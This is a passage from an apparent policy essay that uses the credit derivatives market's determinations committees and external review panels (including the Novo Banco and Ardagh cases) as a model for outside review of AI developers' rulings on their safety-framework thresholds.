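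OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same version dropped persuasion as a tracked category of risk. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day.

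These clauses make a company's duties depend on events that others can arrange. A rival could announce that it was about to finish a powerful model, and Anthropic might then lack the clear evidence it needs to keep its first promise in force. Under OpenAI's clause, another company's careless release could lead OpenAI to lower its standard. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's change to justify lowering its own. An outside panel could at least check whether the rival's model was comparable before any company relaxed its commitments.

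### Freezing the rules for a pending model

A developer that adopted the credit market's rule on pending cases would first have to define when a case begins. A determinations committee can go by the date of the question before it, but an AI company usually has a model in training. If training counted as a pending case, a ban on changing the framework while a case was pending would be effectively permanent.

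Laws and codes also call for companies to update their frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice, includes a log of changes and a reassessment at least once a year.

Attaching the rules to each model would be more practical. A model would be judged by the framework in force when its main training run began, and changes would apply to later models. Starting the case when testers find something worrying would be too late, because a company could already have changed a threshold that it had unknowingly crossed. Zinner reported that Anthropic told investors in November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards.

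The company's progress as a whole can meet the AI research threshold, so this threshold needs a different starting point. The simplest would be the beginning of each reporting period. The August Risk Report would then have had to use the April wording, even though Anthropic had revised that wording a week before the date the report covered.

The freeze should apply only to changes that weaken the rules. In the credit market, any change helps one side at the expense of the other, so it makes sense to keep all changes out of a pending case. But an AI developer should be free to add a threshold or strengthen a safeguard immediately. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company thought its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and would involve outside organisations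 in revising it. OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory without waiting for the revision, and then ruled on Astra under the existing Critical threshold. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

Someone would have to decide whether a change weakened the rules, and companies and their critics are likely to disagree. Anthropic described its April 2026 changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some changes to the AI research threshold were substantive. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions about models, a combination of powers that the credit market has tried to separate. Anthropic could fix part of this problem by letting the trust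 veto any change that might affect a pending ruling.

Advance notice of changes would also help. California's SB 53 gives a company up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its justification, whereas in the credit market at least 30 days must pass before a vote on a change. Anthropic's policy requires publication by the day a change takes effect, which is stricter than the law but gives outsiders no time to object. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, two of them only 27 days after the previous one. A 30-day notice period would have forced it to combine some of these, which would probably have done little harm.

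The credit market is less useful as a guide if a frozen rule turns out to be bad. If Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 by the earlier weapons threshold, it might have had to declare a crossing because of wording it had already said was too broad. One solution is to publish a ruling under each version of the threshold and apply the stricter ruling, unless an outside reviewer agrees that the old wording was a mistake. The company would sometimes have to apply safeguards it considered unnecessary, but it would have a strong reason to draft the next threshold more carefully.

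A freeze would have delayed the February 2026 rewrite but not prevented it. The old promise to pause would still have covered models already in training, but not later ones. A seller of credit protection cannot drop an obligation this way, even with plenty of notice, because the buyer would have to agree. To bind itself in the same way, an AI developer would have to make its promise to someone who could refuse to cancel it, such as a government or a large customer.

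## Review and appeal

Judges can disagree about a case or get it wrong even when the rules stay fixed. The credit market handles disagreements through external review, in which three outsiders choose between the committee's competing answers. It has almost no remedy when 80% of the committee agrees on a wrong answer.

### How external review works

A question goes to external review automatically if a determinations committee votes on it and no answer gets 80% of the votes. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) sets out the procedure, which also covers other questions that need 80%, such as which debts belong on the final list for an auction.

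The reviewers come from a regional pool of judges, senior barristers and people with at least ten years' experience in relevant law, business or academic work. Any ISDA member can nominate someone, and a simple majority of the committee can approve them. People who have worked for a committee member in the past three years are not eligible.

After a committee splits, everyone in the pool of potential reviewers normally has until 5 p.m. on the next business day to disclose conflicts of interest, including any investment in the borrower. The committee can appoint three reviewers by unanimous vote. Otherwise it can exclude candidates by an 80% vote, and the secretary draws the remaining reviewers at random. A side that could not get 80% of the vote for its answer will therefore struggle to get a panel it likes.

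Each side appoints advocates at its own expense, and any ISDA member can submit a brief of up to 20 double-spaced pages. The reviewers can't speak to one side's advocates without giving the other side's advocates a chance to join. If all three reviewers want a hearing, each side normally gets an hour. The reviewers may consider only information that was available when the committee voted. If relevant new information appears, a simple majority of the committee can withdraw the question and vote again, and the reviewers can also return the question to the committee.

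Briefs are due within seven business days of the referral, and the decision is due within five business days after that, so a review should take at most 12 business days. The committee can change the timetable if 80% of its members agree, and in practice reviews have taken longer.

Each of the three reviewers must pick one of the competing answers as the "better answer", and two votes are enough. An answer needs two votes whether 11 of the committee's 15 members supported it or only four did. The reviewers publish their votes and reasons, including any dissent, and their answer binds the market as if the committee had given it.

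External review resolves split committee votes and does not give the losing party a right of appeal. If the committee votes ten to one against a credit event, a buyer of protection cannot take the case to the reviewers, however bad the ruling. No one can appeal the reviewers' decision either. Linklaters acknowledged in ISDA's 2024 review that the structure "has no appeals process". A trader can ask again if the facts change, as happened with Greece, but this doesn't help if the committee misread the definitions the first time.

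### The first four reviews

The first external review concerned CEMEX (GlobalCapital, *CEMEX*), and the reviewers found that a restructuring had occurred (announcement carried by DerivSource). The next three concerned Caesars, Novo Banco and Sears, and a fifth case arose in 2025 (Alderson, *Ardagh CDS trigger referred to external panel after splitting DC*).

| Borrower | Question | Committee's vote | Reviewers' answer |
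|---|---|---|---|
| CEMEX, 2009 | Had a restructuring occurred? | 6 yes, 9 no | Yes |
| Caesars, 2015 | Had a failure to pay occurred? | Neither side reached 80% | No |
| Novo Banco, 2016 | Had a governmental intervention occurred? | 4 yes, 11 no | No |
| Sears, 2018 | Did certain loans qualify for the auction? | 7 of 15 voted yes | Yes |
| Ardagh, 2025 | Had a restructuring occurred? | 4 yes, 7 no | Yes |

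The Caesars case depended on one badly drafted sentence. In December 2014, a company in the casino group owed about $18.5 million to redeem some of its notes and about $41.3 million in interest on the same day. It paid only the redemption amount. The interest had a 30-day grace period, but the redemption had none. The "yes" side relied on that sentence, which treated a payment as made if the paying agent held enough for "all principal and interest then due". The agent did not hold enough for both, so on this reading the company had also missed the redemption payment, and a credit event had occurred immediately.

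The reviewers asked the "yes" side's lawyer whether adding the words "but only if" would make the clause clearer, and the lawyer agreed that it would. External Review Panel (2015) unanimously rejected the "yes" reading because it would have removed a grace period that the notes clearly provided for elsewhere.

In the Sears case, everyone agreed that there would be an auction, but not on which loans it should include. Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2018) recorded seven votes for including certain loans that lenders could sell only to approved buyers, such as institutions with more than $300 million in capital. External Review Panel (2018) unanimously agreed with the seven because the leading dealers could meet the conditions for approval. It asked how a New York court would read the definitions, and warned that its decision should apply only to Sears.

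### Novo Banco

In August 2014, the Portuguese central bank split the failing Banco Espírito Santo into a "good" bank, Novo Banco, and a "bad" bank that kept the old name. On 29 December 2015, it moved five senior bonds from the good bank back to the bad one, so their holders depended on the bad bank for payment. Euromoney put the swaps outstanding on Novo Banco at $432 million.

The definition of a governmental intervention covered "a mandatory cancellation, conversion or exchange" of a debt, and any event with "an analogous effect". It did not mention moving a debt to a different borrower. The "yes" side argued that the transfer had an analogous effect because the authorities could have achieved the same result through an exchange, by cancelling the bonds and having the bad bank issue new ones.

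The External Review Panel's *Novo Banco External Review* (2016) explains why all three reviewers disagreed. The bonds still existed on the same terms, so nobody had cancelled, converted or exchanged them. The drafters had used "transfer" in the previous clause, about changes in who owns a bond, so they had probably left it out of this one deliberately. The reviewers also thought the "yes" reading would make the carefully drafted list of events almost pointless. They took the looser phrase to cover only events that narrowly miss the list, perhaps because of a legal technicality.

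This careful reading gave traders a fairly predictable list, but a bondholder might reasonably think a change of borrower matters more than many of the items on it. The committee had not yet decided the separate question of whether the swaps should follow the bonds to the bad bank.

The committee split on 12 January 2016 and then had to find reviewers, because nobody had appointed any for Europe. It asked for nominations the next day, chose a panel on 19 January, and got the panel's answer on 15 February, almost five weeks after the vote.

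### Ardagh: the split

Ardagh, a packaging group, signed a rescue agreement with many of its creditors on 28 July 2025. Holders of its unsecured notes would exchange their debt for shares. Holders of its secured notes would get new notes with a weaker claim on the company's assets. A related company's "PIK" notes, which can pay interest in the form of more debt, would also become shares. If holders of 90% of either the secured or the unsecured notes consented, they could impose the new terms on the rest of that class.

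In August, the committee ruled that this was not yet a restructuring. BNP Paribas was the only firm to vote "yes". At that stage, Ardagh might still have had to use a court process or another method to complete the deal.

On 29 September, Ardagh formally asked noteholders for their consent and announced that more than 90% of each group had already agreed to the terms. The committee received a new question on 7 October. On 21 October, Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas and Mizuho voted "yes", while Citadel, Citibank, Deutsche Bank, Elliott, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and PIMCO voted "no", according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees.

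Getting the question to the reviewers was untidy. Traders submitted more questions as Ardagh made further announcements, and on 5 November the committee withdrew the first question to consider the newer ones (Bloomberg Government, *CDS Panel Gets Another Question on Ardagh After Results Notice*, 2025). The committee split again on 7 November, with the same firms on each side (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025). It voted again on the first question on 19 November, and no firm changed sides. The reviewers eventually had to answer the same question as of four dates, the earliest of which was 7 October.

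The date mattered because the rescue was completed on 12 November. If the restructuring had occurred only then, the unsecured notes would already have become shares and an auction might have had nothing suitable left to price, so buyers could have won the ruling and still received very little. Milbank's *Submission to the External Review Panel on behalf of an ISDA Member* argued that this result would make the swaps "unmarketable".

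### Does a conditional agreement bind everyone?

A restructuring can occur when the new terms take effect, when the borrower announces them in a form that binds all holders, or when the borrower agrees on them with enough holders "to bind all holders". Both sides accepted that only the third of these could apply before 12 November.

Weiniger, Firth and colleagues argued in *Written Materials in Support of the “No” Position* that there was no agreement until Ardagh accepted the noteholders' consents, probably on 12 November. They also argued that any earlier agreement would have been conditional, so it could not yet have bound holders who had not consented. The conditions included the end of a US antitrust waiting period and the consent of other lenders. Ardagh also still needed a solution for the PIK notes, because it intended to complete the whole deal or none of it.

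A supporting brief on the same side argued that nobody was bound until every condition had been met. At the hearing, the "no" side's lawyer took the softer position that conditions would not matter if they were only administrative or a formality. This avoided the odd result that one missing signature could prevent a credit event, but someone would have to decide which conditions were important. The reviewers counted the different versions of this test and wrote: "A test which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive."

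The first of the "yes" side's two arguments was that an agreement counted as soon as the holders who had signed it had the power to bind the others, even if they had not yet used that power. The reviewers rejected this because the other two kinds of restructuring both require that the terms actually bind everyone.

The second argument was that the agreement already bound everyone. Under English law, a condition can delay what the parties have to do without preventing a contract from existing. Someone who agrees to buy a house if the seller gets planning permission can't simply withdraw while the council decides. Noteholders who had never agreed were bound too, because the terms of their notes let a large majority decide for them.

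The External Review Panel accepted this argument in its *Decision* of 15 December 2025. It thought that requiring every condition to be met would leave almost no difference between agreeing new terms and putting them into effect. A committee would also have to know which conditions remained, and that information is often private.

Their reading means a credit event can occur even if the deal later collapses. The reviewers accepted this and pointed out that bankruptcy can work in a similar way. A petition to wind up a company can count as a credit event if no court dismisses it within 30 days, even if one dismisses it on day 31.

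The reviewers ruled unanimously that the restructuring had occurred by 29 September, so the answer was "yes" for all four dates. Their treatment of the PIK notes is a weak point. They relied on Ardagh already having support for a lesser condition, which needed only half of the PIK holders. The "no" brief had argued that meeting this condition would merely help Ardagh start a court process. But if an agreement can bind people even when its conditions are unmet, accepting that argument probably would not have changed the result.

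Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* put the affected swaps at more than $3.5 billion across 1,100 contracts. Jones Day represented the "yes" side. The figure is the total amount of protection, so the payments would be smaller. An auction would set the payments, and the committee did not approve its terms until 2 March 2026.

### What the reviews suggest

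By simple majority, the committees would have decided both CEMEX and Ardagh the opposite way. In Sears, too, the reviewers chose an answer that fewer than half of the committee had supported. Requiring an 80% majority and sending split votes to outside reviewers has therefore changed some important results.

The reviewers were also unanimous in at least four of the five cases. On Ardagh, three lawyers without a stake all disagreed with the seven firms that voted "no", which is a little awkward for the firms but does not prove that they voted for their own profit, or that the reviewers were right. The reviewers had full written arguments and a hearing, which the committee lacked.

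The cases also show how small the pool of experts is. IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025) identified Simon Firth as the leader of the 2024 review. His firm, Linklaters, represented six of the seven "no" voters in the Ardagh case. Firth was named on their brief, although Matthew Weiniger argued the case at the hearing, and Milbank cited Firth's own textbook against them. Two of the three Ardagh reviewers had taken part in the Novo Banco case, Adrian Beltrami as a reviewer and Timothy Howe as the lawyer for the losing "yes" side. None of this is improper, since lawyers work for different clients, but a market that wants reviewers with no earlier involvement may have trouble finding them.

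The pool of reviewers had improved only slightly since Novo Banco. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *External Review Panel List* (2025) had four names for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in September 2025. The committee added a fifth, Stephen Robins, in early November, after it had split. He became the third Ardagh reviewer.

Lawyers showed the reviewers several earlier committee decisions, but the reviewers found the published information so "skeletal" that they did not think it safe to rely on. This is a good argument for the draft rule that would have committees explain their decisions.

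### What a court can do

A trader who loses a ruling has little hope in court. The standard contract makes the committee's answer binding, so a buyer who sued a seller for payment after a "no" would be asking a judge to ignore their agreement. Suing the committee is also difficult. Under the 2014 definitions, traders agree not to hold members or reviewers liable for their work, even if they were negligent, unless they committed fraud or wilful misconduct. Outsiders would struggle to prove either, because the public cannot see the firms' positions or their discussions.

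No court seems to have overturned a committee's ruling in a reported case, or directly tested whether it could. The Hovnanian lawsuit was against the investor and the company that planned the missed payment, not a committee, and the parties settled before the court decided whether the plan was legal. In 2016, GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* called the committee "the only recourse the market has" for settling swaps.

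Courts still have an indirect influence, because reviewers try to read the definitions as an English or New York judge would. Fear of lawsuits also deters some firms from serving on the committees. That fear has some basis, since Linklaters heard that written arguments to the committees often came with threats of litigation.

Anyone who ruled on AI thresholds would need similar protection. A developer that lost a month of sales because of a ruling might sue, and a small nonprofit evaluator could go bankrupt defending itself even if it had done nothing wrong. Linklaters expected independent lawyers on the credit committees to have professional insurance, but insurers may be less willing to cover judgments about catastrophic risks.

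The credit market's limit on liability works because every trader agrees to it. People harmed by an AI model would not have agreed to such a limit, so a contract between a developer and its reviewers could not take away their right to sue. Only a law could do that. It should probably protect the reviewers but not the developer, since the fear of being sued is one of the few things that might make a developer reconsider a bad ruling.

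### Who can challenge an AI company's ruling

Nobody outside an AI company has a general right to make it reconsider a threshold ruling, but several groups can put some pressure on the company to do so.

Employees are the most likely to know that a ruling is wrong. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer cannot punish them for telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such problems internally, and update them monthly on the investigation. These provisions are useful, but they do not cover an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a worrying result. They also do not require anyone to rule again after an employee complains.

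A company's board has more power. OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. But directors and trustees depend on management for much of what they know. If the people who made the ruling also brief the board, the board may never hear the best argument against the ruling.

The California Attorney General can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own safety framework. A court might eventually interpret a threshold in such a case, but the case could easily last longer than the model stays on the market. A fine also would not settle whether the model was dangerous.

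Customers can stop buying the model, but that is a blunt response, and they have to know that something is wrong. A large customer, such as a government department or a bank, could do better by negotiating a right to an outside review when it signs the contract. The review would mostly protect that customer, but it would also be useful to everyone else if the contract allowed publication.

Members of the public can only complain, which sometimes works up to a point. The Midas Project's questions led Google to say more about its testing of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, and the group's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex led OpenAI to defend its reading in public, but each company decided when it had said enough.

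### What a right to review would need

The credit committees' external review starts only when committee members disagree, so it would achieve little if an AI company copied it unchanged. The committees include firms that may have opposing interests, but an AI company's managers mostly want the same answer. If they all agreed on a convenient but wrong answer, nobody would refer the decision to external reviewers.

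A company could still start by letting internal disagreement trigger outside review. Suppose ten members of its safety group vote on whether a model is below a threshold. If three or more think it is not, the question could go to outside reviewers automatically, so nobody would have to risk their career by complaining. The vote would have to be kept secret from management, but the company could undermine the rule by choosing agreeable members.

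Outsiders would need the right to ask whether a threshold was crossed. It would make sense to give that right to employees, regulators and evaluators who had tested the model. Competitors would be tempted to use it to delay a rival, so it might be better to let them supply evidence but not start a case. Others could apply if they had specific evidence, and one reviewer could be enough to accept the question, much as one committee member can accept a signed request in the credit market.

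Someone would also have to argue that the model had crossed the threshold. On the credit committees, the firms on each side pay for their own lawyers. In an AI case, the developer would pay for its own side, but the other side would need public money or a compulsory fund, and an advocate the developer did not choose.

The rule limiting reviewers to what the committee knew would also need to change. It is fair to traders, who need a ruling about a particular date, but the public cares more about whether a model is dangerous now than about whether the developer's ruling was reasonable when it was made. Reviewers should therefore be able to consider new test results themselves. If new results sent the case back to the developer, the developer could delay an unwelcome decision by running another test.

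Reviewers would also have to work much faster than they did in the Ardagh case, where the answer came 69 days after the first October question. If someone had challenged OpenAI's rulings on GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release, a 69-day review would have ended six days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The credit market's official timetable of 12 business days might be realistic, but only if the reviewers had been chosen and had secure access to the model and test results before anyone asked a question.

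For AI, the reviewers should ask whether the developer has shown that the chance of a crossing is below a limit published in advance, and keep the safeguards in place until it has. Choosing the "better answer" would be the wrong test because it is a version of "more likely than not", which is too high a standard when a missed crossing is the worse error.

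## How markets responded to contested rulings

A trader who loses a ruling on a credit event usually cannot appeal, but can pay less for the next contract, stop trading, or press for better wording. Traders have done all three to some extent. The evidence is clearest for changes to contract wording, while it is hard to show that disputed rulings led many traders to stop trading.

### What prices reveal before a ruling

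When a borrower is in trouble, the price of protection depends on how likely a credit event is and how much it would pay. A brief for the "yes" side in the Ardagh case, published by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2025), gives the example of bonds trading at 60% of face value. The swap's implied payout is then 40%, weighted by the chance of a credit event. Ignoring the regular fees:

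price of protection ≈ chance of a credit event × (100% − expected auction price)

If traders see a 75% chance that the committee will rule "yes", protection on $10 million of debt costs about $3 million. A "yes" raises its value to $4 million, and a "no" cuts it to almost nothing unless the borrower might still default later. A big price move after a ruling therefore shows that traders had been unsure of the outcome, not that the committee got it wrong.

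Prices before the ruling are also ambiguous. A price of 30% fits either a 75% chance of a 40% payout or a 50% chance of a 60% payout. In the Ardagh case, traders were unsure both whether a credit event would occur in time and which debt would set the auction price, so no one could tell from the swap's price alone which doubt was greater.

Some investors held Ardagh bonds together with credit default swaps that insured them, a combination called a basis package. If the swap is sure to pay, a bond bought for 60 and a swap bought for 40 should together return about 100. If traders start to doubt that the swap will pay, the package loses value even though the borrower is no weaker. Alderson's *Ardagh to deliver?* reported that such doubts were unsettling these packages while Ardagh was still negotiating with its creditors. The doubts therefore began before the committee split, which suggests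 that the contract's wording caused at least some of them.

Greece offers a clearer check on whether swaps did their job. The auction on 19 March 2012 set a price of 21.5%, so buyers received 78.5% of the amount they had covered. Bondholders had received €31.50 of new bonds and €15 of notes for each €100 of old bonds. If all the new bonds were worth 21.5% of face value (some were worth rather more), the package was worth:

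€31.50 × 21.5% + €15 ≈ €21.80

Bondholders lost about €78 per €100 of old bonds, almost exactly what the swaps paid. This match was largely luck, because Greece had already exchanged most of the old bonds and the auction priced the new ones. If Greece had instead handed over only €6.80 of new bonds, paying enough interest to trade at full face value, bondholders would have lost just as much, but the auction price would have been 100% and the swaps would have paid nothing.

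Novo Banco and Credit Suisse are poor tests because the committee ruled that no credit event had occurred, so there was no auction. Prices around those rulings would also be hard to interpret. By the time the committee considered Credit Suisse in May 2023, UBS had agreed to take the bank over, which made an ordinary default much less likely and would have made protection cheaper whatever the committee decided.

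### The fight over the Ardagh auction

The external reviewers ruled in December 2025 that Ardagh had suffered a credit event by 29 September. The payout on the swaps still depended on whether the unsecured notes, which had become shares on 12 November, could enter the auction.

The secured debt was trading close to face value, according to The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson’s junk-rated Ardagh*, so an auction without the unsecured notes would have led to small payouts. Suppose the secured debt was worth 95% of face value and the shares that replaced the unsecured notes were worth 20%. A buyer with $10 million of protection would receive $500,000 if the secured debt set the price, but $8 million if the shares did.

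The EMEA Determinations Committee, which covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa, put both kinds of notes on its first list on 17 December. On 30 December it published a challenge from Arini, a London investment firm that was one of Ardagh's largest bondholders and had helped to arrange the rescue. Several people told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that Arini had also sold a lot of protection on the company and would have to pay more if the unsecured notes counted.

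The reviewers had ruled for the buyers, deciding that the rescue agreement already bound every noteholder by September. Arini used that ruling against the buyers. It argued that if the agreement was already binding, the unsecured notes were certain to disappear, so the committee should treat their outstanding balance as zero. Otherwise, Arini said, the notes would be "Schrödinger's Obligations", both debt and shares at once. It also accused the committee of trying "to reverse-engineer a particular economic outcome".

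Two funds that opposed Arini, Tresidor and Laurion, replied on 5 January. Tresidor argued that the terms of the notes had not yet been amended when the swaps were triggered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Funds Push Back on Arini in Battle Over Ardagh CDS Auction* (2026). This seems the better argument, since a loan that the borrower will repay next month is still a debt today. But Arini had a point about the committee's method, because nobody could deliver the notes any more and the committee would have to adjust the auction terms to let traders deliver what had replaced them.

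On 9 January the committee rejected the challenge. Citibank and PIMCO dissented, according to 9fin, a news service that covers risky corporate debt. If the other nine firms all voted to include the notes, the majority was 82%. If Deutsche Bank abstained, as it did in later votes on the auction, the majority was exactly 80%. Either way, one more dissenter would have sent the case back to external reviewers.

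Citibank and PIMCO had also voted that there was no credit event, so each firm favoured sellers of protection in both votes. We would expect this from firms voting for their own profit, but also from firms that consistently read the contract strictly. The other five firms that had voted "no" on the credit event did not dissent this time, which is mild evidence that they were not simply trying to reduce the payout.

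The committee then met at least 15 more times to settle the terms. Under the final version, a trader settling a €1 million contract by reference to the unsecured notes would deliver 46,240 shares in Ardagh's new holding company. For those shares to be worth the full €1 million, leaving the buyer with no gain, each would have to be worth about €21.63:

€1,000,000 ÷ 46,240 ≈ €21.63

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees recorded that Goldman Sachs still voted against these terms on 2 March. The committee had set the auction for 11 March 2026, 155 days after the first October question, although the normal timetable is less than 30 days.

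Narrative Radar, a website of machine-written news summaries, put the total payout at $174 million. This is weak evidence, and calculating an auction price from it would require knowing how much protection was settled. Contracts on Ardagh alone would not give that amount, because the company was also part of a CDS index.

### Leaving before the answer

Some buyers of protection on Ardagh left the trade before the ruling. The net amount of protection fell 28%, from about $230 million at the start of June 2025 to $165 million at the end of October, according to Bloomberg's *CDS Payout Uncertainty Is Pushing Investors Out of Ardagh Trade*. The net amount offsets each firm's purchases against its sales, so it is much smaller than the $3.5 billion of contracts that Jones Day counted.

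John Williams, a lawyer at Milbank who represented some of the buyers, told Bloomberg that many people had "exited their position even though they felt like they had the right take". They turned out to be right about the credit event, but anyone who had already sold their protection could not collect.

Williams had an interest in making the delay look harmful, and the figures don't show how much of the fall the delay caused. Some contracts may have expired, and daily figures by maturity would help separate investors who left from those whose contracts ran out. Most of the five months also came before the first October question, and all but the last ten days came before the committee split. Investors may have been reacting to the terms of the rescue, or to the committee's ruling in August that there had not yet been a credit event.

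Leaving the market can also be a mistake because contested settlements sometimes end well for buyers. Holders of protection on the cosmetics company Avon feared in 2024 that their contracts would be worthless because so little debt qualified for the auction, but they received large payouts, according to *Avon CDS holders win payout despite narrow debt auction*. In January 2025, an auction for the Swedish debt collector Intrum produced a 24% payout. *Intrum auction gives CDS buyers minimal payout* reported that this was largely in line with bond prices, despite restrictions on many of the bonds. An investor who follows these cases might conclude that protection usually pays out, though the process is stressful.

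### Volumes did not collapse

ISDA's *CDS Market Dynamics* (2026) shows no general collapse in trading after disputed rulings, which suggests that they did not badly damage trust in the product. Trading in single-name CDS, which cover one borrower, rose from $2.0 trillion in 2021 to $3.3 trillion in 2023, the year of the Credit Suisse ruling. It was $2.8 trillion in 2025, still above its 2022 level.

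The regional figures are less reassuring. Europe's share of single-name trading fell from 54.2% in 2023 to 48.9% in 2025. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives a rough comparison:

| Single-name CDS trading | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $1.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | −23% |
| Everywhere else | $1.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion | −5% |

The fall in Europe's share after 2023 is consistent with the Credit Suisse ruling having put people off European contracts, but 2023 was an unusual year to start from. In its first quarter, when several American banks failed and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse, single-name trading was 85% above its average for the previous four quarters. ISDA suggested that the takeover might explain Europe's high share that year. If so, some of the later fall was a return to normal after a banking panic, though we can't tell from the table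 how much.

The Ardagh dispute did not produce an obvious drop in trading either. Although the dispute ran until March, global single-name CDS trading reached $1.7 trillion in the first half of 2026, up 19.8% on a year earlier. But ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026), which covers only trades reported in the US, shows that single-name CDS trading fell 2.8% for companies and rose 13.7% for governments.

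Later in 2026, fear about AI companies' debts caused a much sharper rise in CDS trading. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* cites Morgan Stanley figures for seven companies, including Oracle, Meta and Nvidia. Weekly trading in their CDS averaged more than $9 billion in September, up from less than $2 billion in July. St. Clair (2026), in *AI has taken over the CDS market*, cautioned against reading this as a return to the boom years, because a few companies accounted for the surge.

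More trading doesn't necessarily mean more trust. A nervous lender with heavy exposure to Oracle may buy protection despite doubting the committees, because the alternatives are worse. Trading volume reflects both how much people need a hedge and how far they trust it, and the need clearly grew in 2026. A better measure of distrust would compare the price of a basis package on a company whose restructuring might not count as a credit event with the price of one on a company likely to file for bankruptcy.

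### Other causes of the long decline

The CDS market is much smaller than it was before the financial crisis, but the timing of the decline doesn't fit disputed rulings as the cause. Outstanding contracts peaked at almost $60 trillion at the end of 2007, before the committees existed, and had nearly halved by December 2010. By then only one case, CEMEX, had gone to external review.

*Counterparty risk and contract volumes in the credit default swap market* (2010), published by the Bank for International Settlements, attributed the fall in outstanding volume to efforts to reduce the risk of a trading partner failing. For example, a dealer might have bought $10 million of protection from one firm and sold the same protection to another. If all three agree to replace the two contracts with one between the outside firms, the outstanding total falls by $10 million but nobody has more or less protection.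 Such efforts eliminated more than $65 trillion of offsetting positions. Meanwhile, turnover kept rising, so people were still using the swaps.

The later decline has several possible causes. Aldasoro and Ehlers, in *The credit default swap market* (2018), described a shift towards standard index products and clearing houses, which made it easier to cancel out offsetting contracts. An index covers many borrowers, so an investor worried about European companies in general can buy one index contract instead of protection on dozens of individual companies, and one disputed ruling then matters much less to that investor. By 2025, indices accounted for 93.3% of all CDS trading.

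Distrust of rulings could have pushed some investors towards indices, so index trading is not entirely a rival explanation. But indices are also cheaper to trade and easier to get out of. Of the 751 single names that traded in the last quarter of 2025, only 20 averaged ten or more trades a day, and 14 of these were governments. Most of the rest have never been the subject of a famous dispute. Thin trading also discourages further trading, because an investor who doubts that they can sell a contract later has less reason to buy it.

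Regulation is the hardest cause to separate from the rulings. Since November 2012, eight months after the Greek ruling, the European Union has banned investors from buying CDS on its members' government debt unless they have something to hedge. If trading in those contracts fell afterwards, the cause could be the ban or a loss of faith in the contracts. Stricter capital rules also made it more expensive for banks to hold swaps of all kinds.

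Contested rulings therefore do not appear to have caused the decline up to 2010, and it is unproven that they caused it after that. A smaller effect is quite plausible. A researcher could look for one by comparing contracts that seemed less reliable after a disputed ruling with similar contracts that the ruling did not affect. For example, they could compare protection on banks' subordinated debt with protection on their senior debt, before and after the Credit Suisse ruling.

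### The 2014 definitions

ISDA published new definitions in February 2014, and the market began using them that September, two and a half years after the Greek ruling. The changes addressed the risk that swaps would pay too little because suitable debt was no longer available to set the payout.

In February 2013, the Dutch government nationalised the bank SNS and took its subordinated bonds from their holders, who received nothing at the time. The auction that set the payout on credit protection therefore had to use senior debt, which was worth far more. As a result, buyers of protection on the subordinated bonds received only a small part of what the bondholders had lost. Greece had narrowly avoided the same problem.

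The new definitions made three relevant changes:

- They added governmental intervention as a credit event for banks, so that buyers did not have to fit a rescue into the older definition of a restructuring.
- They allowed "asset package delivery" for banks and governments. If an exchange or rescue replaces a bond with other assets, the auction can use whatever the bondholder received, even if that is nothing.
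- They separated senior from subordinated contracts on banks.

With asset package delivery, the auction in the hypothetical version of the Greek exchange would price the whole package of bonds and notes. The package would be worth €21.80 for each €100 of old debt, so the swaps would pay 78.2% instead of nothing.

The rewrite solved a real problem, but its new wording led to later disputes. The reviewers in the Novo Banco case had to decide whether the new credit event covered moving a bond to a different bank. The separation of senior and junior debt led to the "no" on Credit Suisse. These disputes are a reason not to expect a rewrite to end the arguments, but they don't necessarily mean this one failed, because buyers and sellers at least knew about the new wording when they agreed a price.

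Asset package delivery also did not cover ordinary companies. When Ardagh's unsecured notes turned into shares, the committee had to build a similar arrangement into the auction terms. The EMEA Determinations Committee's *EMEA DC Meeting Statement* (2026) mentions extra provisions for delivering a "Composite Package" and warns that these might need further changes. The same difficulty had therefore arisen in 2012 and 2025, and the fix made in between covered only the kinds of borrower that had caused trouble.

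The rules may be rewritten again. For the French telecoms company Altice France, the committee had to consider whether an auction could use "locked-up" bonds, whose holders have promised to support a rescue and may be restricted in selling them. By February 2026, ISDA was consulting on a uniform approach to such debt, according to Clifford Chance's *Insights on Derivatives* (2026). Some may oppose terms that are more generous to protection buyers. *Ardagh CDS outcome satisfies some, but presents more questions* reported that some market participants feared the outcome would strengthen those buyers' position.

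### Why both sides want clearer wording

The loser of a credit ruling usually expects to trade again, so it has reason to seek better wording in future contracts. The winner may agree to the change. Suppose an investor would pay $300,000 for a contract that was certain to pay after a real default. If the investor thinks there is a one in five chance that a technicality would prevent payment, the contract is worth only about $240,000 to them. A seller who offers clearer wording may therefore be able to charge more.

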